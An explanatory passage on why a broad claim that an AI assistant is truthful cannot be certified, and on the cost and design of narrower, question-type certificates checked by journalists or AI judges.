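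The claim "this system is truthful" has none of these parts. It doesn't specify a type of question, so a certifier can't draw a representative sample. It has no date or version, so nobody can tell when it has expired. It also covers contested questions, where judges may disagree about the right answer. Under Evans and colleagues' strict definition, a single false statement refutes the claim, and journalists found significant inaccuracies in a fifth of the assistants' answers. If "truthful" only means rarely stating falsehoods, the claim depends on what "rarely" means. For an assistant that answers a million questions a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 false answers daily.

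One objection to narrow certificates is that they cover too little to be useful, because people ask an assistant about everything. A developer could obtain one for each of 100 question types, but at 1,000 questions per type, someone would have to check 100,000 answers every month or so. Journalists in the broadcasters' audit judged about 11 answers each, so at that rate the work would take about 9,000 journalists. Certifiers would therefore need AI judges to do most of the checking, and would have to widen every bound to allow for the judges' mistakes. Alternatively, they could certify only the types of question where a false answer does the most harm, such as the dose of a medicine, and leave the rest to audits and complaints.
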